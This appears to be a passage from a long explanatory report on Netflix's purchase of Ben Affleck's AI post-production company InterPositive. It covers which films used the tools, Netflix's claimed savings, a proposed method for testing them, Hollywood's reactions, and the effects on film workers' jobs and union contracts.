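Amazon's approach is the closest to Netflix's, except that Amazon is building the tools itself. Its film and television arm, Amazon MGM Studios, set up a small AI group in 2025 under the executive Albert Cheng. One of the group's aims is to keep characters consistent from shot to shot, which InterPositive's production models are also meant to do. In February 2026, Amazon was preparing to begin a closed test for outside partners in March. Amazon also owns one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, so it had less need than Netflix to buy technical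 expertise.

In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence was mostly meant to let fans make short clips, whereas InterPositive's software is for finishing films. In late March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and Disney's planned investment did not go ahead. Netflix owns InterPositive, so it can't lose the software because another company shuts it down, but it now has to pay for the upkeep.

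Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, chose a partnership, agreeing in September 2024 to let Runway train a custom model on its library of films and series. A year later, the trade press reported that the work had gone more slowly than planned, partly because one studio's library was too small. Lionsgate said it was pleased with the partnership. If the reports were right, Peters's data test may be unreliable, because owning thousands of finished films may not be enough to train a good video model. InterPositive avoided the problem by starting from open models.

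### Can other productions use the tools?

Kulkarni and The Next Web report that Netflix will offer InterPositive's tools to its creative partners and doesn't plan to sell them commercially. Productions without ties to Netflix therefore almost certainly can't get the tools at present.

In the statement Netflix published, Affleck seemed to promise wider access, saying he looked forward to "providing the broader creative community with access to what we build". He may have meant only the filmmakers who work with Netflix, a much larger group than the few people who had tried the tools by then. If he meant everyone in film, Netflix hasn't repeated the promise.

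The Next Web also states that the tools "will be exclusive to Netflix productions". This goes a little further than what it attributes to Netflix, because a company with no plans to sell a tool could still lend it out or give it away. In 2016, Netflix released VMAF, its software for measuring video quality, for anyone to use, and much of the streaming industry adopted it. But VMAF became more useful to Netflix as other companies used it, while Netflix would give up an advantage by sharing InterPositive's tools.

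Even under the narrow version, some of Netflix's competitors will probably see the tools in use. Sarandos said on the April call that Warner Bros. produces the comedy *Running Point* for Netflix. If the show's makers chose to use InterPositive's software, people working for a rival studio would learn how to use it well.

Limiting the tools to creative partners is harder when one of them is making a film for another studio. Artists Equity still makes films for cinemas with Sony, and Affleck could well want to use the software he invented on one of them. Netflix would have to decide whether "creative partners" refers to people or to projects. If it means people, a director with one Netflix film could take the tools to another studio, and very little of the exclusivity would be left. Netflix probably means projects, but it hasn't said so.

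## What have the tools been used for since the sale?

David Fincher's *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* and Affleck's *Animals*, both prominent Netflix films, have probably used InterPositive's tools. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported Fincher's use of them, but the evidence for *Animals* is circumstantial. The savings Netflix announced in July came from generative AI in general, which its productions can get from many suppliers. Its letter to shareholders doesn't connect the savings with InterPositive.

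### Generative AI in 300 titles

In the July letter, Netflix (2026) told shareholders that roughly 300 of its titles had used generative AI workflows in 2026, mostly in post-production. The count covers everything from early concept work to final delivery, so a series could qualify because its designers sketched sets with an image generator, even if the finished episodes contain no AI images. A film with one repaired shot presumably counts the same as a film with a long AI-generated battle sequence.

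InterPositive probably worked on only a small share of the 300 titles. Netflix had announced the purchase only 19 weeks earlier. To work on all 300 in that time, InterPositive's 16 staff would have had to take on about 16 productions a week and train a separate model for each. The software was also still unfinished in March. On the July earnings call, Sarandos described the results of the acquisition as "early days" (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*).

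Some coverage makes the two easy to confuse. The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations*, from November, mentions the 300 titles right after InterPositive and dates the announcement to the previous month, although it was four months old. A reader could easily conclude that Netflix had put Affleck's software into hundreds of productions within six months of buying it.

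### *The American Experiment*, *Glory* and *Brasil 70*

Netflix's most specific claim about savings concerns *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary series with Martin Sheen as the voice of George Washington. Gerut reports that Sarandos said the series included 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, made "twice as fast and at half the cost". That is a lot of footage for an effects team, about 24,500 frames at 24 frames a second. It is 255 times as long as the four-second rooftop jump.

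Gerut doesn't name the software or say what the figures were measured against. Netflix's letter refers to "traditional methods", which could mean building a battle with conventional effects or filming it with hundreds of extras in uniform. Those would cost very different amounts. The two figures may also reflect the same gain, because effects budgets are mostly wages, so a team that finishes in half the hours will usually cost about half as much.

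The saving also depends on whether the producers would have paid for the conventional version. Many history documentaries show battles with paintings, maps and a narrator because staging them is too expensive. Suppose conventional effects for the 17 minutes would have cost $4 million and AI cut that to $2 million. If the producers had already budgeted the $4 million, Netflix saved $2 million. If they would otherwise have used paintings for $200,000, Netflix spent $1.8 million more and got a more vivid series. Netflix told shareholders that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without generative AI. Netflix saved nothing on those shots, although the audience may have got something better.

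Sarandos's figures are still believable. In July 2025, before Netflix owned InterPositive, he said that a building collapse in *The Eternaut* had taken a tenth of the time that conventional effects would have needed. InterPositive's 2024 patent application also projected that its tools would cut the cost of effects by about half. But in Gerut's account of the call, Sarandos didn't say that those tools had made the 17 minutes, though he also discussed the acquisition and would have had every reason to mention it if they had.

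Netflix's letter lists *The American Experiment* with *Glory*, from India, and *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, from Brazil, as titles that used generative AI for "highly complex sequences". Its examples are enhanced crowds, historical battles and establishing shots (wide views that show where a scene takes place), but it doesn't match them to the titles. *Glory* is a boxing drama and *Brasil 70* is about the football team that won the 1970 World Cup, so both probably needed full stands. The battles are most likely from *The American Experiment*.

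For crowd scenes, for example, the fair comparison is between AI and the methods film crews already use, not between AI and hiring 50,000 people. Crews have long filled stadiums cheaply by filming the same few hundred extras in one block of seats after another and combining the shots. Since around 2000, they have also used software that animates thousands of digital figures. AI may still be faster than these methods, particularly when the camera moves.

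The three titles are also unlikely to be typical of the other 297 or so, because a company choosing examples for its shareholders will pick ones that went well. The average saving is probably smaller than the one Sarandos quoted.

### *Animals*

In *Animals*, Affleck plays a Los Angeles mayoral candidate who has to raise a ransom for his kidnapped son. *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*, a Russian article by the pseudonymous Неизвестный режиссёр that links to Deadline's report, says Affleck told the Screentime conference that AI had let the production work faster, mainly in post-production, and do things that would otherwise have been out of reach. The News International also reports that AI was used in post-production.

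Affleck was reluctant to identify the shots because filmmakers are "trying to foster the illusion of reality", as reported in GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"*. That reason is fair nine days before a thriller's release but weaker afterwards, since effects companies routinely publish before-and-after videos of their work once a film is out. He could also have given a total without identifying any shots. Danny Boyle, who directed *Ink* for Netflix, said his film used "about 30 seconds" of AI, according to GamesRadar+. Affleck may also have wanted to keep viewers from pausing the film to look for mistakes.

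Affleck's claim that *Animals* is an example of ethical AI use is harder to accept. In the remarks The A.V. Club quotes, he calls it "a good example" because "it's a very human movie". That describes the story and perhaps the acting, but a very human film could still use an actor's face without permission. A better defence would cover what the tools changed, whether the actors approved any changes to their performances, and what footage the models had learned from. As both director and lead actor, Affleck could consent to any change to his own scenes, but his co-stars, including Kerry Washington, Gillian Anderson and Steven Yeun, would each have had to decide for themselves.

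GamesRadar+ interprets his point as a contrast with typing a prompt and seeing what comes out. If he meant that, the claim is more reasonable, though it sets a low standard. Starting from filmed footage gives the director more control, but that doesn't answer objections from actors or effects artists.

Affleck very probably used InterPositive's tools on the film. He invented them, and they are designed for the stage of production where he says he mostly used AI. He also says he judges tools by what they were trained on, which would favour one that his own company trained. The A.V. Club assumes he used them, asking why a successful businessman and director would do otherwise. But the reports of his conference remarks don't name the software. He could have used several products, since effects suppliers usually bring their own.

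In November, The A.V. Club listed *Animals* with *Ink* and Ava DuVernay's *14th* as Netflix films that had faced accusations of using AI. The accusation against *Animals* is weak evidence of the tools' quality, because Affleck had volunteered before the film came out that it used AI, and viewers who knew that would have been looking for it.

### David Fincher and *Cliff Booth*

Bloomberg's March article on the price of InterPositive also reported that David Fincher was using the company's tools, according to *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026). The A.V. Club quotes the same article as referring to "an upcoming film starring Brad Pitt". Pitt plays an ageing stuntman in Fincher's *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, which continues the story of *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*. Landymore and The A.V. Club both rely on the Bloomberg article. It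 appeared within a week of the announcement, so Fincher had almost certainly started using the tools before the sale.

On the podcast *The Big Picture* in late November, Fincher explained some of his use of AI. An actor may give the best physical performance in one take and the best line reading in another. Previously, editors could choose one take, ask the actor to record the line again in a studio (a process called ADR), or lay the better reading over the better picture where the audience couldn't clearly see the actor's mouth. Fincher used AI to join the picture from one take to the voice from another and reshape the lips to fit, according to *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*, Фильм Про's Russian summary of Variety's report. About 5% of the film still needed conventional ADR, which took the actors four or five days to record, and AI did the rest of the lip-sync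 work.

The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* instead presents Fincher's podcast remarks as hypothetical. The two accounts probably describe different parts of the interview. He had already made the lip changes on *Cliff Booth*, while the hypothetical part was a plan for future films. He imagines shooting a scene's main wide take 20 or 25 times with a full crew on a real set, then using AI to correct the focus, remove stray hair from an actor's eyes and make the close-ups. He said the movements would still come from real people, but they would "only have to do it 15 times", as Welch (2026) also reports in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*. Fincher is known for shooting dozens of takes, so this could save many days of shooting.

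Changing an actor's lips isn't among the tasks InterPositive has named, and other companies have sold software for it for years. The British company Flawless used its own software to replace swearing in the 2022 thriller *Fall*. Fincher had also used generative AI before, to tidy the composition of shots in the 4K restoration of *Se7en*, Landymore writes. So he may have used InterPositive's tools for lighting, framing or backgrounds and another company's to change the lips. The credits of *Cliff Booth* list a "generative consultant", which confirms that generative AI had a recognised role in the film but doesn't show whose AI was used.

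With the lip changes, Netflix's use of AI has also moved well beyond wires and weather. The actor did speak the line that way and move that way, but at different times. Many actors would probably prefer this to having a computer invent their performance. But the actor never gave the combined performance, which the director chose afterwards.

### Complaints about the pictures

Viewers at early screenings in November complained that the AI was easy to see. Landymore quotes Patrick Tomasso, a filmmaker and critic, who wrote that it was "some of the most blatant and egregious AI use" he had seen in a studio film. The faults he lists include faces that change during a scene, odd physics, garbled fine lines, and artificial-looking signs, fire and traffic. He also says whole-body performances have been swapped. A Next Best Picture reviewer, quoted by The A.V. Club, found the AI "noticeably distracting".

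Some of these faults are better evidence than others. A film about a stuntman is likely to put the star's face on a double's body, and conventional face replacement can also make a face look different from one shot to the next. Fire and traffic made with ordinary computer graphics often look wrong. Garbled fine lines are a better clue, because video models often lose small details. Landymore also mentions a moment in the trailer where two people sit backwards on a wagon, seemingly holding the reins of horses behind them. A video model could easily make that mistake, but in a film about stunts it might be a joke.

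According to Фильм Про, Fincher admitted in the podcast interview that a few shots weren't perfect yet and said he expected to be able to fix them. He recorded the interview before critics had seen the film. Netflix scheduled the streaming release for a month after the cinema release, which would give him time to replace the worst shots.

The changing faces would be a serious failure for InterPositive's tools if they produced them, because consistency is the tools' main selling point. But if the faces came from another supplier's software or an artist working by hand, they wouldn't be evidence about InterPositive's tools. Viewers can't tell how the faces were made by watching the film. Fincher or Netflix could settle this by listing the AI shots and the tool used for each.

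Sarandos defended the film at an investor conference on 7 December. According to *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made Cliff Booth Possible, Not Just Cheaper* (Bryant, 2026), he said that AI had made the film possible as well as cheaper, and that it had cut only some menial technical work while people still did the creative work. The first claim is plausible, because saving enough technical work could make an unaffordable film affordable. The claim about menial work doesn't fit the lip changes very well. Matching a mouth to a new line is tedious for an artist, but it also let Fincher build a performance out of two takes.

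### Results and staff changes in October

*Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) reports that Netflix's profit for July to September rose 44% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, while revenue rose 12%. A tax dispute in Brazil had cost Netflix about $619 million in the same quarter of 2025, which made the later profit look better by comparison. Netflix also spreads the cost of a film or series over several years, so a cheaper effects shot in 2026 would reduce its reported costs only gradually. For these reasons, the gap between profit growth and revenue growth is not a measure of savings from AI.

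Total spending on programmes is no better a measure. On the July call, Netflix (2026) said its content expense would grow faster in 2026 than its average of 8% a year over the previous five years. Sarandos said that savings from AI "will likely be reinvested into more content", so he doesn't expect the total to fall even if the tools work.

Netflix announced in October that it would cut about 6% of its staff, and attributed the cuts to "organizational changes". They came to nearly 1,000 positions in a workforce of about 16,000. ABC News' *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026) called them the company's biggest round of job cuts in years. InterPositive's 16 people were about 0.1% of that workforce, so the total doesn't show whether any of them lost their jobs.

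Netflix's change of chief content officer may matter more to the tools. Peter Rice replaced Bela Bajaria on 26 October. Bajaria had publicly promoted the InterPositive purchase, in which Rice had no public part. Rice may be just as keen on the tools, but he has less reason to defend them if directors dislike them.

### How to test whether the tools save money

Netflix could find out fairly cheaply whether InterPositive's tools save money, and may already have done so privately. It would need to compare similar shots. If a production gives the easy shots to the new software and the hard ones to experienced artists, as it naturally will, the software will look cheaper even if it saves nothing. A good test would group a film's shots by task and difficulty, then randomly assign half of each group to the tools and half to conventional effects.

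Netflix would also have to count the costs of training the film's own model, computing, artists' time checking results, and redoing failed shots with conventional effects. In an invented example, a conventional shot costs $5,000, a first attempt with the tool costs $2,000, and training and checking the model costs $60,000. If artists had to redo a quarter of the shots conventionally, Netflix would save money only if it used the tool on at least 35 shots.

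| Cost | Film with 40 such shots | Film with 400 such shots |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional effects for every shot | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| First attempts with the tool | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Training and checking the model | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Redoing a quarter of the shots | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Total with the tool | $190,000 | $1,360,000 |
| Saving | 5% | 32% |

The smaller film saves 5%, although a manager who looked only at first attempts would report a saving of 60% on both films. The smaller film would lose money if the tool failed on a third of its shots. If Fincher repairs shots in *Cliff Booth* between its cinema and streaming releases, the calculation should include the cost of those repairs.

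Cheaper shots save money only if they are good enough, and the arguments over *Cliff Booth* show why the judges shouldn't know how each shot was made. People who expect AI will blame it for ordinary mistakes, while an executive who has just paid for the software may overlook real flaws. Netflix could make some shots both with and without AI, then show the two versions to effects supervisors in random order, on a cinema screen and in the context of the scene. A supervisor who couldn't tell them apart would pick out the AI version in about 20 of 40 pairs, and would get 27 or more right by luck only about once in 50 attempts. Making a second version of 40 shots at $5,000 each would cost $200,000, about 0.03% of what Netflix paid for the company.

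The supervisors should also say which version they prefer, because a viewer may notice AI in a shot and still like it better. Actors should judge the shots that change their own faces or voices, since they are the most likely to notice a lost half-smile.

Testing whether the tools make better films is harder. When AI supplies a shot that the production couldn't otherwise afford, the fair comparison is with the same film without that shot. Netflix could show the two cuts to separate test audiences and ask how much they enjoyed the film and whether anything confused them. One extra shot of feet leaving a ledge will rarely change the answers much, so Netflix would need large audiences or films in which the tools supplied whole sequences.

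## How did Hollywood react?

Hollywood reacted calmly to the purchase in March 2026. Most people who commented approved, and the main union for film crews declined to comment. Critics and subscribers responded more angrily in July, after Netflix told shareholders how widely its productions were using AI, and again in October, when Affleck discussed using it in *Animals*. Nobody seems to have polled film workers or audiences about the deal, so it isn't clear how many people shared either view.

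### Who said what

The tools' most valuable endorsement came from David Fincher, who used them, apparently before the sale. His use carries weight because he has no known stake in InterPositive and is famous for rejecting takes that most directors would accept. But he has worked with Netflix since *House of Cards* in 2013, so he isn't a complete outsider.

Other prominent directors and actors seem to have said little for or against the purchase in March. Their silence is weak evidence of approval, because Netflix hires many of them and they may want to work with Affleck.

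Guillermo del Toro, one of the best-known directors working with Netflix, said in October 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI. Gerut quotes the remark in an article that also covers InterPositive, but del Toro was not responding to the deal. He was promoting his *Frankenstein*, five months before Netflix announced the purchase.

Editors and cinematographers have said almost nothing on the record about the deal. Many of them belong to the crew union, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), which said it doesn't comment on mergers and acquisitions, Michigan Public reported. No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s $600M Bet on AI* tried to reassure them that "the goal isn't to replace the DP" (director of photography, or cinematographer). One of its examples of a problem the AI could fix is a coffee cup that moves between takes, which an editor might otherwise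 have to cut around.

When the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, presented its new contract in 2026, its president, Sean Astin, said he felt "very confident" about what the union had achieved in limiting computer-made performers (RedShark News, 2026). He was not talking about InterPositive.

Visual effects artists had the most obvious reason to object. The Express Tribune's *Between a bot and a hard place* presents the purchase as a threat to artists in India, South Korea, the Philippines and Latin America, who correct colour, light and continuity frame by frame. These artists barely appear in the March coverage, but they may still have objected, because Hollywood's trade papers seldom interview them. In November 2024, Affleck had already "set off a firestorm among the rank-and-file" of effects workers by saying their business was in trouble, according to an article on the law firm Perkins Coie's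 website.

People who run AI companies were curious and a little sceptical. Bryn Mooser, chief executive of the AI film studio Asteria, told TheWrap that the purchase was "a good move" because filmmakers trust Affleck. Asteria also needs filmmakers to accept AI, so Mooser benefits if Affleck wins them over. Another source, who works with AI start-ups, told TheWrap they had asked around and found nobody who knew of InterPositive. TheWrap mainly questioned whether such a small and secretive company could deliver what it promised.

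No studio executives outside Netflix seem to have commented publicly. The day before the announcement, Netflix's finance chief, Spence Neumann, told an investor conference, "We're also pro-human." TheWrap took this as a sign of how nervous the industry had become.

Some well-known producers spoke about AI that autumn without discussing the deal. In *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*, Lang (2026) reports that Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, urged artists to negotiate for consent, credit and pay, but said little about those who lose their jobs. In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, Woods (2026), who produced *Kids*, compares AI with the arrival of sound, digital cameras and computer graphics, and accepts that artists have legitimate worries about ownership, pay and consent.

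### March, July and October

TheWrap wrote in March that Netflix and Affleck had seemingly found a way to embrace AI "without freaking everyone out". The timing helped them, because people in film had just spent weeks worrying about Seedance, which could produce a video of a fist fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt from a short prompt. A tool for correcting the light in a close-up seemed less threatening.

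Reactions didn't immediately change when the price leaked later that month. The website No Film School ran a largely approving article with the $600 million figure in its headline.

The exact price became widely known in July, within days of Netflix telling shareholders that about 300 titles had used generative AI and Sarandos saying that AI footage in a documentary had cost half as much as the alternative. TechRadar writer Rowan Davies called the purchase "another reason to cancel my subscription". He also complained about cancelled dramas, too many reality shows and the use of AI to recreate Gene Wilder's voice for a Wonka-themed programme. *Hate generative AI?*, by May (2026), suggested on 25 July that people who hate the technology might boycott Netflix.

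The July complaints were probably more about Netflix's use of AI in general than about the price of one company. If the price alone had caused them, they should have appeared in March. However, some of the difference between the March and July articles may come from their audiences, since No Film School writes for filmmakers and TechRadar's readers mostly just watch films.

Any boycott was too small to visibly affect Netflix's results. Revenue for July to September was 12% higher than a year earlier, as Netflix had forecast on 16 July. Mass cancellations would probably have caused a shortfall. But nobody outside the company could have detected the loss of 325,000 protesting households, which would have been only about 0.1% of subscribers.

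By October, the argument was about Affleck himself and his film *Animals*. The A.V. Club wrote that he had thrown the subject of AI into the film's publicity "like a live grenade". Affleck had also become more combative, dismissing the prediction that AI will eliminate half of white-collar jobs as "propaganda" (Fore, 2026, *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*). But in the same interview, he said he worried about students relying on AI and about "learned helplessness".

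Affleck's refusal to identify the AI shots made him harder to defend. He compared himself to a magician, but magicians don't also ask the audience to believe that their tricks are ethical. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults in June 2025, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. The survey didn't ask about feature films, and many viewers who want to know about a faked news photograph may not care about a repaired sky in a movie. Still, the result suggests that Affleck shouldn't assume audiences prefer not to know.

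### Sarandos's defence

When an analyst asked in April why Netflix bought InterPositive, Ted Sarandos said that AI can't replace great artists but can give them better tools. "It takes a great artist to make great art", he said, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's transcript. He also argues that the money AI saves will probably pay for more programmes.

Sarandos's statement is a sensible answer to people who fear that Netflix will replace directors with prompts, but it is much less reassuring for effects artists. It would still be true if a great director needed 40 people to combine images on one film and only 25 on the next.

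In April, he gave little evidence that the tools are better. He said filmmakers were using AI for set references, planning shots and preparing effects sequences. According to CinemaBlend, he had given almost the same list a year earlier, long before Netflix owned InterPositive.

He also said that AI makes film sets safer, a benefit he thought people discussed too little. Although he didn't mention it, InterPositive's tools could make safety wires cheaper to remove from footage, so stunt coordinators could add a second wire or use a thicker one without worrying about the effects bill.

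Sarandos made a more specific case for InterPositive in an interview covered by the What's on Netflix article *Netflix Co-CEO Ted Sarandos Talks AI*. The article says reshoots and extra shots can use up to 20% of a production's budget. A crew may have to rebuild a set and fly in actors who have since changed their hair or weight for another role. On a $30 million film, 20% would be $6 million, so a tool that replaced a third of that work could save $2 million.

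But 20% is the top of the range, and the tools suit only some reshoots, such as adding a missing view of a door. Studios also order reshoots because an ending doesn't work or a character seems unsympathetic. Fixing those problems usually takes new writing and acting, and Netflix says the tools aren't for supplying the acting.

The last part of the argument, about reinvesting the savings, came on the July call. It is believable because Netflix already plans to spend more on programmes. However, Sarandos also said on the call that this spending grows more slowly than revenue. For 2026, Netflix forecast growth of about 10% in content expense and 13% to 14% in revenue. Netflix can therefore reinvest the savings without spending more than it had planned.

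Reinvestment also may not help the people who lost the original work. Netflix could save $100,000 on a thriller's effects and spend it on a boxing match. Reinvestment could also pay for more programmes without making them better, and Sarandos usually says the point is to make them better.

His emphasis has moved between quality and cost, as the table shows.

| When | Setting | What he said about quality | What he said about cost |
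|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, before the purchase | Earnings call | Making films 10% better is the bigger opportunity | He was answering James Cameron's idea of making them 50% cheaper |
| March 2026 | Politico interview and a visit to Brussels | Speed and price don't matter unless the result is better | AI can make production cheaper |
| April 2026 | Earnings call | Artists will get better tools | Nothing in his answer on AI |
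| July 2026 | Earnings call | Quality can improve | 17 minutes of footage at half the cost, with savings likely to go into more programmes |
| December 2026 | Investor conference | Better films are a much bigger business than cheaper ones | "Cheaper is fine" |

He puts quality first in most of these remarks. In the Politico interview, he said, "I don't think faster and cheaper matters if it's not better," according to Business Insider's *How Netflix thinks AI can help it fight off rivals* (2026). GMT8 Press' *Netflix co-CEO discusses AI movie production and dubbing* (2026) reports that he made a similar argument in Brussels, where he was also urging regulators to keep streaming rules simple. By December, Bryant reports, he was using the argument to defend Fincher's film.

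Sarandos talks about art in public, but he doesn't always talk about money to investors. When he answered the question about AI in April, he didn't mention savings. He may have done so in July because investors wanted to see a return on rising costs. One analyst asked on the July call how faster growth in content expense would lead to faster revenue growth, and a documentary sequence made at half the cost was a helpful example.

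Sarandos says quality matters most, but he has given figures for speed and cost and none for quality. Greg Peters told investors in April that Netflix has its own measure of how much members value what they watch, and that it had just reached a record. Netflix could probably use that measure to compare similar titles made with and without the tools. The comparison would be rough, because a popular actor or a good script affects viewers far more than a visual fix such as a corrected shadow.

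### Should filmmakers trust Affleck on AI?

Supporters of the deal point out that a working director built the tools. Kimberly Owczarski, who studies media franchises at Texas Christian University, told NPR that Affleck's standing as a star, filmmaker and producer gives "substantial weight" to his promotion of responsible AI. Affleck has also had to finish films with missing shots and bad light, so he probably knows which repairs an audience will accept.

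The A.V. Club objects that the tools do jobs a trained employee would do "for things like money and benefits". Affleck knows post-production mainly as a director, and directors ask for changes that other people carry out. That makes him a good judge of whether a tool helps directors, but not of what it does to effects artists.

Supporters also stress that the tools start from footage a crew has already shot. EMARKETER's *Netflix's InterPositive AI deal favors optimization over automation* says the system doesn't train on content without consent and can't generate a new project without existing material. In a Netflix video quoted by TheWrap, Affleck says the tool works because "it's trained on the character that the actor has already built". The need for existing footage is the best argument for the tools, because a studio must still hire a cast and crew and shoot most of a film before using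 them.

Critics have good answers to both the consent claim and Affleck's remark about actors. According to TheWrap, InterPositive said in March that it had trained its model without public or copyright-protected material. That may be true of the soundstage footage, but nobody has shown it of the open models Affleck's team started from. Affleck's remark also supports a claim he didn't make, that if the tool depends on a character an actor built, the actor deserves a say in what the tool does with it, and perhaps a payment.

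Critics mainly object that the tools do work people now earn a living from. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who called deals like this one "literally just a mass layoff". Supporters reply that much of this work is tedious, and TheWrap describes it as "grunt work" that wastes time and money.

Affleck replied that films using AI employ as many people as before, and "in fact, more people technically". He didn't name the films or give numbers. Even if he is right, the amount of paid work could still fall. Suppose 50 artists used to work on a film's effects for 10 weeks, and 55 now work on them for six. More people are employed, but paid work has fallen from 500 weeks to 330, or by about a third.

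A better reply is that cheaper effects may lead studios to order more of them. If each shot takes half the labour and Netflix orders twice as many shots, the artists have as much work as before. Affleck suggested something similar in 2024, saying AI might allow two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year instead of one (Fortune, 2024). This could happen, but only if studios want many more effects. Netflix's planned 10% rise in content expense is far too small to pay for doubling all of its production, though Netflix could shift more of the money to effects.

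Critics also object that the reassurances come from people who profit from the tools. They are right to discount praise from Affleck and Netflix. But Netflix has already paid nearly all of the price, so Affleck has less to gain from promoting the tools now than he did before the sale. He still has a reputation to protect, works as a senior advisor, and may receive a small further payment.

Affleck has a stake in the tools, but people with a stake in a product can still be right about it, and they often know it best. Filmmakers can evaluate his claims without deciding whether he is honest. Before agreeing to use the tools, a director could ask Netflix for the list of built-in restraints and the names of crew members who have used the tools. An effects supervisor could ask how many weeks of work the last production needed.

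Both sides think Affleck's fame makes Netflix's AI tools easier for filmmakers to accept, but they disagree about whether that is good. TheWrap called the purchase "a smart play" because his credibility lets Netflix present itself as a safe place to explore AI. Critics worry that directors who accept the tools because they like Affleck may not look closely at the training data or at what happens to their crews. InterPositive's own plan for "ambassadors" suggests that winning directors over this way is a deliberate strategy.

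But Affleck's fame has brought the tools far more scrutiny than they would have had if 16 unknown engineers had sold them to Netflix. Reporters have searched his patents, compared his speeches and questioned him about his film.

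## Do the tools threaten film workers' jobs?

InterPositive's tools probably reduce the paid hours needed for many of the shots they handle. Clean-up artists, compositors and reshoot crews are most at risk. Nobody has published a count of jobs lost to the tools, and film employment in Los Angeles had already fallen steeply, mostly for other reasons, before Netflix bought the company. Union contracts protect actors' faces and voices much better than effects artists' jobs, and most effects artists have no union contract.

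### Who does the work now

The table lists the tools' tasks and the people who do them now. The expected changes are estimates, because Netflix hasn't published working hours for any of these tasks.

| Task | Who does it now | Likely change in hours per shot | Who needs to approve the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing wires and blemishes | Paint and clean-up artists | Large fall | Effects supervisor |
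| Replacing backgrounds | Compositors, background painters, location crews | Moderate to large fall | Effects supervisor and director |
| Matching colour | Colourists and their assistants | Small fall | Colourist and cinematographer |
| Relighting | Colourists and compositors, or a lighting crew on a reshoot | Rise in post-production, fall on set | Cinematographer, and the actor if the face changes noticeably |
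| Reframing | Editors and effects artists | Small fall | Director and cinematographer |
| Supplying missing shots | Reshoot crews, doubles and actors | Large fall if the crew would have reshot | Director, and any actor who appears |

Clean-up is the most exposed work. If an artist needs 16 hours to paint the wire out of the rooftop jump but only four to check and correct the tool's version, the shot takes a quarter of the work. Effects companies often give clean-up to new artists, who learn from it before moving on to compositing. With fewer of these jobs, the industry could later run short of experienced compositors.

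Using AI to create a missing shot could remove even more work. Filming the performer's feet leaving the ledge might take an eight-hour day for a crew of 20, including electricians, make-up artists and drivers, or 160 hours of work. An effects artist might make the same shot with AI in 16 hours. But many productions would never have gone back to the roof to film it. If the editor would otherwise have cut around the gap, using the tool adds 16 hours of work without removing any.

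Lighting crews still have to light the original scene, but a producer who knows that someone can fix the light later may give them less time to do it. That would shorten the day for everyone on set and move some of the work to colourists and compositors.

The tools should create some work, since someone has to prepare the dailies for training, run the model, compare its output with the original footage and record what each actor has agreed to. Experienced supervisors may also have more shots to judge. This work is unlikely to replace all the hours lost on the same film, because halving an effects budget would almost certainly mean spending less on wages.

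### Actors have the strongest protection

The writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 shut Hollywood down for a combined 191 days, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. They ended with limits on using AI to write scripts and rules on consent and pay for digital replicas (computer-made likenesses of real performers). The directors had already settled without a strike. Writers, actors and directors agreed to new four-year contracts in 2026.

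SAG-AFTRA members approved the actors' contract with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported. It runs from July 2026 to June 2030. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the contract makes clear that a replica of an actor has the same protections whether it is made from a scan or from footage shot for the film. This matters for InterPositive because a model trained on a film's dailies could produce a replica without a scan.

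A studio doesn't always need an actor's consent to alter a performance. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), which the new contract builds on, requires no consent if the performance stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It also exempts changes for purposes such as continuity, clarity, visual effects and "an adjustment in dialogue".

The studio could therefore remove the performer's wire, replace the skyline and probably relight the close-up without asking the performer. It would need consent to generate the performer's grief at a friend's death, and would have to give a reasonably specific description of the planned use. David Fincher's lip changes are harder to classify. The exemption for dialogue probably covers them if the actor spoke the scripted line in another take.

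In 2026 the actors also closed a loophole in the definition of "scripted". The word now refers only to a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene. A studio can no longer write new action during editing and treat it as part of the original script.

Consent doesn't guarantee extra pay. If a replica performs a scene that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the studio generally has to pay the actor for the days it saved. But it owes nothing extra for altering a scene the actor did perform with a replica. One example in the 2023 agreement is moving an actor from the front seat of a car to the back. A missing reaction shot would usually belong to a scene the actor had performed, so the actor could refuse the use of a replica but would have to negotiate any fee.

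As an added protection for background actors, a studio can't use their replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras that the union contract covers for a scene. A stadium crowd can be far larger than that number, however, so the rule limits but doesn't rule out the 70% saving on background actors that InterPositive once projected.

If a studio invents a performer instead of copying one, it must notify the union and bargain. The studios say they don't intend to put an invented performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define the phrase.

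### The training rules miss InterPositive

The rule in the actors' contract on training AI with their performances almost certainly doesn't apply to InterPositive's production models. A studio has to notify the union only when an unaffiliated company pays to use the performances to train a generative AI system that is available to the public. Netflix owns InterPositive and doesn't sell the tools, so training a model on a film's dailies meets none of those conditions.

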